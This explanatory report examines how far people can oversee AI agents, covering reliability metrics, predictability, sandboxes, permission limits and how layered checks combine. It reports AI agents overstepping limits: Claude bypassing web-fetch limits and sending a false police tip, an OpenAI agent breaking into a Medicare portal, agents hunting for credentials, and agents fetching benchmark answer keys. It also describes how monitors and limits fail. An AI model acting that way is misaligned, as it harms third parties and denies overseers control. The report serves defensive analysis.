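Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline's customer service and changes bookings or issues refunds for simulated customers. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

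The protocol called for five runs of each task, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The team also reworded each task five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with 20% probability.

Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton found the same pattern when it added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models on the dashboard. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

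The gain is small partly because the metrics are meant to be independent of ability, so even a weak early model can score high. Claude 3 Haiku, an early model, completed only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks, but it failed so regularly that its outcome consistency was 0.76. Tool faults didn't lower its success rate, so it got the maximum score for that part of robustness. Its overall reliability was 0.70, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.5, which completed 79.5% of the tasks.

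Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from ability by arguing that two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can identify, while the other fails on different tasks each time. That is a good reason to publish both success rates and reliability scores, but not to read a flat reliability score as a lack of progress, since an operator would much rather supervise an agent that reliably succeeds than one that reliably fails.

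Agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where scores on the rewording metric ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. So an agent that passed the developer's tests with "remove duplicate records" may do something else when a colleague types "clean up the customer list".

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, but discrimination did not improve everywhere. The table gives results from the dashboard's pages on Google's models, GAIA, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The last column shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by always predicting the model's average success rate, *p*. That score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*).

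| Benchmark and model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
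| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is close to the agent that always reports 80% confidence. On τ-bench it succeeded about four times in five and was fairly well calibrated, but its discrimination was 0.52, barely better than guessing. On GAIA it answered many more questions correctly than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence was much less useful for identifying wrong answers.

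In five of the seven rows, the constant forecast scores higher than the agent's own assessment, and for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench the two score the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair because an agent doesn't know its average on a benchmark in advance, though a company that has tested the agent does. Some agents do better, such as the one with the highest reliability on GAIA, which had a calibration of 0.97, a discrimination of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the constant forecast.

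The last column also shows a weakness in the framework, which uses only the Brier score to represent predictability in the overall average. If an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80%, the score for a constant forecast equal to that rate rises from 0.76 to 0.84, even though the agent is no better at identifying its failures. A company should therefore look at discrimination directly.

Differences in discrimination on τ-bench are uncertain. Running each of the 26 tasks five times at a success rate of 80% produces only about 26 failures, so the margin of error is at best roughly ±0.1. The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 may be real, but the data don't firmly establish it.

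Errors in a benchmark also distort the scores, since an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration was 0.56 on the original 50 airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 without errors. A company that builds its own test would have to check its answers carefully. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only one harness per benchmark, and that switching off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

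### Confidence that arrives after the action

The word "predictability" covers at least three abilities: the agent's assessment of its own success, a tester's forecast of how often the agent will fail, and the operator's ability to foresee the agent's next action. A high score for one doesn't guarantee a high score for the others.

The Princeton scores measure the agent's self-assessment, which the agent gives only after the task is over. This is early enough to help a developer decide which bug fixes to review, but too late to stop the agent from deleting customer records, which she would then have to try to restore from a backup.

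The agent also assesses itself with the full record of the run, including any errors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that in τ-bench, the simulated customer's reactions may give the agent a further clue. An agent making a forecast before the first step would have less information, so these scores don't measure how well it would predict its own failures while the developer could still refuse permission.

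Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent because ordinary users of commercial models have few alternatives. Inspecting a model's internal calculations could give a better estimate, but companies don't give customers access to those calculations. A second model could review each run, though this takes time and money.

### What a tester can forecast

In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition fits agents yet, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list all the tasks an agent will face, and its surroundings keep changing.

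Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more optimistic about traditional methods. They hold that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the shop, such a claim might be that, on copies of the customer database with at most 10,000 duplicates, the agent deletes a genuine record in fewer than one run in a hundred. A tester can check this claim, but not a claim that the agent is reliable in general.

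The forecast can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person. An agent that stops to ask which database is live would do well by this standard but poorly on a test that rewards only finished clean-ups.

The forecast, like the score for a set of instructions, goes out of date when the system changes, so Pan and colleagues want testers to repeat the affected tests. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with a memory can change even if nobody touches its settings. The shop's agent might remember that the developer approved merging two accounts during one clean-up, and treat that as approval to merge accounts that belong to different people.

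Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing and evaluation practices for their study of military agents. They found that established methods depend on testers being able to define the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the rest. Agents make this harder because they choose their own sources and tools, and because each step's output becomes the next step's input. They conclude that testing can't support broad claims about agents but could, with mature methods, support narrow ones, such as how much an agent's results vary between runs within a limited mission.

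Multiplying separate forecasts is also risky because the agents' errors may not be independent. Suppose one agent misses 10% of wrongly matched records, and the shop adds a second agent that checks the first and also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same record only 1% of the time. But if both run on the same model and miss the same records, the figure could be close to 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model did tend to fail together.

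Tests also predict real use less well if an agent can recognise them, because it may then behave differently. Princeton discovered that the file paths in its GAIA tests contained the benchmark's name, so agents could tell that they were being tested. This removes a reason to assume that no agent changed its behaviour, though it doesn't show that any did. In many other cases, agents went straight to websites that held the answers. Their scores then partly measured their ability to find the answer key, which won't help an agent with the shop's database. Princeton has since removed the name from the paths and blocked common sites that host the answers.

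### Whether the operator can foresee the next action

To step in before harm occurs, the developer has to foresee some of the agent's actions herself. A tester may forecast that one run in a hundred will go wrong, but the developer can't tell from that forecast whether the next command will be a file search or a deletion.

The Princeton results suggest this may be hard even with a fairly consistent agent. Agents tended to use similar types of action in repeated runs but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency scores were 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order, so turning one run into another would require changing almost half the steps. A developer who has watched several clean-ups may know that a deletion is coming without knowing when. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models know more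 ways to solve a problem. If so, more capable agents could be harder to predict.

People also seem to generalise badly from what they have seen an AI do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a study by Vafa and colleagues in which people saw how a human or a language model performed on one task and guessed how it would perform on another. They guessed well for humans and poorly for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for language models too. The developer could easily make this mistake. If the agent has just fixed a bug that two of her colleagues couldn't fix, she may assume that it can tell the live database from a copy, because any person who could fix the bug could do that too.

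An explanation from the agent might help. Researchers call a person's ability to predict a model's output from its explanation **simulatability**. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person sees the input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, output and explanation for one case and predicts the model's output for a changed input. The counterfactual test is closer to the developer's problem, because she has seen the agent handle one set of duplicates and wants to know how it will handle the next.

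*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a test of this kind. Participants see a yes-or-no question, the answer given by a "robot" (actually a language model) and a follow-up question, and predict how the robot will answer the follow-up. The instructions tell them to predict the robot's answer rather than give the one they think is right. The test measures how much their accuracy changes once they also see the robot's explanation. The change can be negative if the explanation misleads them.

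*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports Hong and Roth's finding that a model's step-by-step reasoning is a much better basis for prediction than its statements about which parts of the input were important. But earlier work found that models don't explain themselves consistently when the input changes. An agent can also depart from a good plan when carrying it out, as Passi and Singh saw in the biology laboratory.

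Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model in place of the human predictor. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the model can predict the answer without using the explanation. A correct prediction made this way provides no evidence that the explanation would help the developer.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) asked participants to predict an agent's actions rather than its answers, which is closer to an operator's task. Participants first watched three examples of an agent moving around a grid world. They then saw the first 19 actions of a new run and predicted the next five. But these agents followed short scripts and had only a few possible moves, while a coding agent can write any command. Good predictions in the grid world would therefore be weak evidence that people can predict what a coding agent will do.

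The shop could test this for its own agent by running the operator quiz on recorded runs. At each pause, the developer would estimate how likely the next command is to delete something. Recordings would give everyone the same cases without interrupting real work.

Accuracy and the Brier score would both mislead here, as accuracy does when faults are rare. If 4 of 200 steps are deletions, a developer who gives every step a 2% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.98, but she anticipates none of them. The useful measure is again discrimination, which here means how often she gives a higher probability to a deletion than to another kind of step. With only four deletions, the result would be very uncertain, so the tester should include many more recordings that contain one.

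She could score well and still supervise poorly. A predictable agent gives her less reason to stay alert, and she may foresee a deletion without realising that it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept lower reliability in coding assistants because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a company shouldn't rely on that review to make up for an unpredictable agent.

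## Do limits on time, scope and permissions hold?

Limits hold fairly well when software outside the agent enforces them. Of the three parts of oversight, they depend least on anyone's attention during the run. If the shop's agent can't connect to the live database, it can't delete customer records there, even if the developer predicts its next command wrongly or reads her permission prompts carelessly. But people often configure limits wrongly or switch them off, and an agent can still do harm with the access its task requires.

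### How software enforces a limit

A sandbox limits what a program can do on a computer. When the agent's command tries to open a file or contact a server, the operating system checks the request against a set of rules and blocks it if they don't permit it, whatever the reason for the request. A company can confine the agent to one project folder and send its network traffic through a gateway that allows connections only to approved addresses. A database can also enforce limits. If the developer gives the agent an account that can only read the customer table, the database rejects any attempt to delete records from it.

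An allow-list names the commands an agent may run without asking. Spending and time caps keep a running total and halt the agent when the total reaches a set limit.

An automatic stop responds to what the agent does. The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the run if no user is present. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate of an earlier version, an agent would collect twenty mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 actions on average, so this stop should rarely interrupt ordinary work. However, it counts only the attempts that the automated check catches, so a single disastrous command that gets past the check adds nothing to the count.

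Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter stop that the company uses when testing new models. Software watches for a model trying to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s for least privilege, the principle that a program or person should have only the access a task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to agents at five levels. For the online shop, they come down to these questions:

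- **Tools:** Does the agent have a deletion tool at all?
- **Steps:** Can it use that tool while it is still looking for the bug?
- **Details:** Which table, and how many records, can one deletion cover?
- **Data:** Does a query return whole customer records or only the fields needed to compare them?
- **Delegation:** Does a second agent that only runs the tests also get the database password?

### Written limits and enforced limits

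The developer could also write "never touch the live database" in the agent's instructions. The limit then depends on the model interpreting the sentence correctly and following it.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that handles two kinds of limit differently. If a developer forbids changes to the folder that holds the live system's settings, the software enforces the rule itself. It passes softer advice, such as reusing existing code where possible, to the model as guidance.

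The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. For a simulated cautious developer, a language model judged that four of the changes needed review. Claude Code, which had the developer's rules only as written instructions, asked about two of the four. Hedwig asked about all four and about two changes that needed no review. With a permissive developer, for whom no change needed review, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

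Eleven changes are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because many of Hedwig's questions came from a statistical model of the developer's past decisions. Still, Claude Code made two changes without asking, despite explicit instructions to have them reviewed.

Tests of how well agents respect such limits may also be a poor guide to real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six of these models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did better in real use than in comparable safety tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. It is reassuring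 that the models did better in real use, but a company still can't infer an agent's real rate of compliance from a test score. A read-only database account avoids this problem because it rejects deletions both in tests and in real use.

Enforced limits fail differently, often because they were set up incorrectly. When Anthropic searched the records of recent internal tests, it found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case in which a model broke through the boundary of the company's own sandbox. None of the mistakes led to a compromise of outside systems. In other tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude was told it had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it. The shop could catch a mistake like this by trying to reach the live server from inside the sandbox before the agent starts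 work.

Auto mode combines the two kinds of limit. The agent can't skip the check, but a language model makes the decision, and that model let through 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, that auto mode should never approve even if the user asks for them, though the model still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

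### Five candidate metrics

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate least privilege for agents. The table gives invented figures for the online shop on five possible measures of limits.

| Metric | At the shop | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions used as a share of those granted | 6 of 40 tools, or 15% | Security vendors and researchers report similar figures |
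| Largest loss possible within the limits | $2,100 with caps, more than $8 million without | A proposal with no standard method |
| Share of actions that someone can undo | 999 of 1,000 | Anthropic grades harm partly by reversibility but doesn't report this share |
| Longest unattended run | 30 minutes | Companies report single runs and averages |
| Time from a stop command to a halt | 5 seconds | Easy to measure in a drill, but Anthropic's accounts of auto mode give no figure |

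**Permissions used against permissions granted** is the best established of these. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents can inherit this excess from their users. If a developer signs in with an older type of GitHub access token that covers her repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository she can reach.

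If an agent uses only a small share of its permissions, the shop could remove some of the unused ones. But a high share doesn't prove that the agent needed the access, because agents often choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. An agent that used an administrator's tool to fix a typo would improve its score. The measure also counts permission to read a help page the same as permission to empty a table.

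*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists two tests that measure excess access more directly. FORTIS measures whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task needs, and AuthBench tests whether models can write the smallest sufficient set of permissions.

**The largest possible loss** describes the worst that an agent could do without breaking any limit. If *n*<sub>i</sub> is the greatest number of actions of type *i* that the limits permit, and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the most that one such action can cost, then

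largest loss = Σ *n*<sub>i</sub> × *v*<sub>i</sub>.

If the agent can delete at most 50 records and spend at most $100, and each lost record costs the shop up to $40, the shop could lose up to $2,100. If the agent had the live password, no caps and access to 200,000 customers' records, it could cause $8 million in losses through deletions alone. Calculating the maximum loss doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, which is useful when its behaviour is hard to predict.

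The sum can be too low, though, because permissions can allow more damage together than separately. Reading the customer table or posting to a public website does little damage by itself, but an agent that can do both can publish the table. The two permissions may also belong to different agents that exchange messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking all of a company's agents for such combinations before they run, so that the company can separate the permissions or add an approval step.

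**The share of actions that someone can undo** can be high even when an agent does serious damage. An agent that makes 999 reversible code edits and then permanently deletes the customer table scores 99.9%. The number of irreversible actions is more useful, but their severity matters too. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check because the user can review those changes in the project's version history.

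Whether the shop can undo a deletion depends on how it has set up its systems and which tools the agent uses. A nightly backup restores the customers but not the orders they placed since midnight. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ in how much damage they can do and how easily someone can reverse it. The shop could replace the deletion command with a tool that marks records as inactive, which would clean up the customer list just as well and be easier to undo.

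**The longest unattended run** is growing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. At one action every ten seconds, a seven-hour run would contain about 2,500 actions, compared with 180 in the thirty minutes that the shop's developer allows. But duration is a poor guide to risk unless the agent's permissions are also known, because an agent that works for seven hours on a copy of the database is safer than one that has the password to the live database for ten seconds.

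**The time from a stop command to a halt** is only the last part of the time an agent has to do damage. Suppose an agent is deleting ten records a second. An alarm goes off after 20 seconds, the developer takes a minute to press the stop button, and the agent halts 5 seconds later. By then it has deleted 850 records. Cutting the halt to 1 second would save only 40 of them. Halting the agent may not cancel a command the database has already started, so a drill should measure the time until records stop disappearing.

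### How users loosen limits, and why

A limit on an agent works only while it is switched on, and many people who use coding agents loosen theirs. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets shell commands run without asking the user for approval. Shell commands are text instructions to the operating system, and they can do almost anything the user can.

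Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. An agent can write almost any action as a Python script, so allowing every Python command permits nearly everything. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

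These figures cover one product, and Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing the prompts. They also don't show how many users had other protection, such as a sandbox.

Anthropic's engineers explain the loosening as a trade-off between safety and upkeep. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for every new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break its isolation. Bypassing permission prompts takes no upkeep but gives no protection. Approving each action falls between these two options, but it constantly interrupts the user.

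Allow-lists take work too. The manager of platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck about the tedious cycle of maintaining lists of approved commands by hand, only to have the software reject combinations of them. The shop's cap of 50 deletions per run would be tedious too, because removing 4,000 duplicates would take 80 runs. The developer would soon be tempted to raise the cap.

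A weaker limit that people leave on can protect them better than a stronger one they switch off. Suppose a strict sandbox blocks 99% of harmful actions, but developers turn it off in a quarter of their sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in every session, the sandbox blocks only about 74% of them. A looser sandbox that blocks 80% and always stays on would block more. An auditor should therefore record which limits were active in each session as well as which ones company policy requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks that a limit prevents.

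Software could spare developers some of the work of maintaining permission lists. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies have traditionally granted access by job role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when someone assigns it. But the program would have to interpret the same vague goal as the agent. "Remove duplicate records" could justify permission to delete from the live database or only from a copy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task to set permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could lead to broader access than the user intended.

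The companies in Vorwerck's article combine several limits. Engineers at Nuro ban the most dangerous commands, whatever auto mode would decide. The Garner Health manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic selected these success stories, so they show how companies can arrange limits but not how often the arrangements work.

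### Two incidents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and bypassed limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases to be minimal.

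In the case of the police tip, no limit separated reading a website from acting on it. A rule against submitting forms would have helped, but a list of approved addresses would not have if the police site was on it. The page-fetching tool did have limits, but they had a gap. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This prevents all four kinds of action in those tests, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

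An OpenAI agent caused more serious trouble in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

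A list of approved websites might not have prevented this breach either, because a list for research on medical spending could reasonably have included a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Using a saved copy of the public pages would have been safer than visiting the live portal. A time limit would have had to be very short to prevent the breach, since Information Age places it between about 4 and 5 a.m.

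Withholding passwords would not have stopped the agent, because it used the portal's public interface, which required no password. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That is true, but it applies only to systems that reliably require a credential. An agent may also find a credential elsewhere. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens.

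OpenAI also had no alarm that detected the breach in time. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. A stop button that worked in one second would not have helped, because nobody knew that a breach was happening.

### Harm within permitted scope

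In both incidents, agents went beyond what anyone had authorised. But an agent can also do harm with access its user deliberately gave it. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and it also tried to delete versions on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In a third, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control over the company's cloud account.

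A narrower permission would have prevented the last of these, because the task never required full control. The other two are harder to prevent, because the agent needs permission to delete or cancel something to do its job. The same is true at the shop. A cap of 50 deletions limits how many records the agent can remove, but all 50 could belong to genuine customers who share an email address with someone else. Read-only access would prevent those deletions, but it would also prevent the clean-up.

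Limits can still make this kind of harm easier to repair. The agent could mark the duplicates as inactive, and a separate program could delete them a week later unless someone objects. The developer could look through the list when she has time, without an agent waiting for her answer. If she never opens it, the shop still loses the same customers a week later.

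## Do the parts add up to control?

A week's delay before deletion protects the shop's customers only if the developer opens the list, so the value of one part of oversight can depend on another. Even if a company could measure every part perfectly, it would still need a rule for calculating how much harm the parts prevent together. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but it is harder to account for the fact that a part can score well by itself and do much worse in combination with the others.

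### Why an average fails

Suppose the developer scores 0.9 for understanding her agent and the agent scores 0.9 for predictability, but the score for limits is 0 because the agent has the live password and no restrictions. The average is 0.6, the same as for an arrangement that scores 0.6 on every part. But without limits, nothing can stop a bad deletion that the developer misses.

Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high score under almost any average.

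Their separate safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations).

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one. Even this score can hide a disaster, because an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so better scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety. The shop can use this constraint to identify an unacceptable arrangement, but not to decide whether training the developer or tightening the agent's permissions would prevent more harm.

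### A model of what gets through

To compare such changes, the shop can follow a harmful action past everything that might stop it. Four quantities matter:

- *b* is the share of harmful actions that the limits block.
- *q* is the share of the remaining harmful actions that the operator gets to see.
- *h* is her catch rate, here the share of those she sees that she recognises and tries to stop.
- *t* is the chance that she acts in time.

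She stops an action that has passed the limits only if she sees it, recognises it and acts in time, which has a probability of *q* × *h* × *t*. The share of harmful actions that gets through is therefore

(1 − *b*)(1 − *qht*).

The inputs in the table are illustrative. Only the catch rate of 0.136 comes from an experiment, Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

| Arrangement | *b* | *q* | *h* | *t* | Share that gets through |
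|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.9 | 18.8% |
| Better catch rate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 15.5% |
| Perfect catch rate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 11.0% |
| Tighter limits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.9 | 9.4% |
| No time to act | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0 | 20.0% |

In the starting case, the limits block 800 of 1,000 harmful actions. The operator sees 100 of the other 200, recognises about 14 as harmful and stops about 12 in time, so about 188 get through. Tightening the limits helps more than making her perfect at recognising danger, because she never sees half of the actions the limits miss. If she has no time to act, it makes no difference how many she recognises.

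The three parts of the proposal fit into this model. Operational limits determine *b*, and operator understanding mainly affects *h*. Predictability affects *q*, because a developer who can't check everything has to choose what to look at. In the earlier example, checking the 20 least confident results revealed 4 of the 20 failures (*q* = 0.2) if the agent's confidence was uninformative and 15 (*q* = 0.75) if its discrimination was 0.95. The proposal leaves out the remaining factor, *t*, which is the power to intervene in time.

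The model also gives a lost invoice the same weight as a lost database, and it leaves out false alarms. It doesn't cover harm that builds up from actions that each look fine, such as a week of reasonable refusals to students.

### Two checks that miss the same commands

The formula is correct only if each quantity describes the actions that have passed the earlier stages, so *h* has to be the operator's catch rate for harmful actions that the limits let through. If a company tests the operator on all kinds of dangerous commands and uses that score as *h*, it assumes that she is as good at catching the commands the limits let through as the ones they block.

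We can check this assumption with counts Anthropic published, which compare the paid testers with auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either auto mode or the testers had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the combined figure would have been 90.5%.

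The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the second figure is based on only six caught commands and the true rate could be between about 2% and 11%. A likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and software. The testers and auto mode also decided separately, whereas a developer who knows that an automated check has already passed a command may look at it even less carefully.

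In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that researchers should judge people and AI together, because even an imperfect AI can catch hazards that a person misses. In one example, a person who spots 80% of laboratory hazards works with an AI that spots 70%. Multiplying their miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3, gives a joint miss rate of 6%. But with the same two scores, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the person and the AI never miss the same hazard, to 20%, if the AI misses everything the person misses.

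Radpour recognises that errors shared by the human and the AI are the most dangerous, but expects few of them when the AI only advises or audits. That is plausible for errors caused by tiredness, since software doesn't get tired and auto mode's catch rate didn't fall in long sessions, but less plausible for errors caused by a misleading command.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found that combining people with AI added little. The researchers gave the model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public the same questions, which tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly. A system that chose between the human and AI answers according to their confidence reached 69.3%.

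The gain could have been larger. In 8.9% of cases the AI was wrong and the people were right, so perfect choices about when to ask a person would have brought the total to about 78%. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to show when to ask. In the model above, *q* was low for the cases where people could have helped.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, compared with a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. The help therefore mostly led people to agree with the AI when it was right, which does little to stop its mistakes. Results might differ with experts or newer models.

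### Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem

An operator's catch rate can also depend on how the system has behaved so far. In aviation, complacency means a loss of vigilance that comes from wrongly assuming all is well. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested what causes it.

Twenty-four adults used a flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those the computer missed. The researchers warned them that the computer was not completely reliable.

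For one group, the computer's performance stayed constant. It caught 14 malfunctions in every block for half of these people and nine for the others. For a second group, it alternated between 14 and nine. The computer caught about 72% on average in both groups, so any difference in the combined results came from the people.

Participants with the alternating computer caught more than 80% of its misses after the fourth block, while detection stayed low in the constant group. In the last 20 minutes, the computer corrected no malfunctions. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up. Within that group, detection did not differ significantly between participants whose computer caught 14 malfunctions and those whose computer caught nine, so the computer's consistency seems to have affected detection more than its accuracy did.

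*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported that the effect appeared after about 20 minutes when people had other tasks besides watching the gauges. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well and the computer's consistency made no difference. The shop's developer usually has other work to do while the agent runs, so her situation is closer to the one where the effect appeared. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

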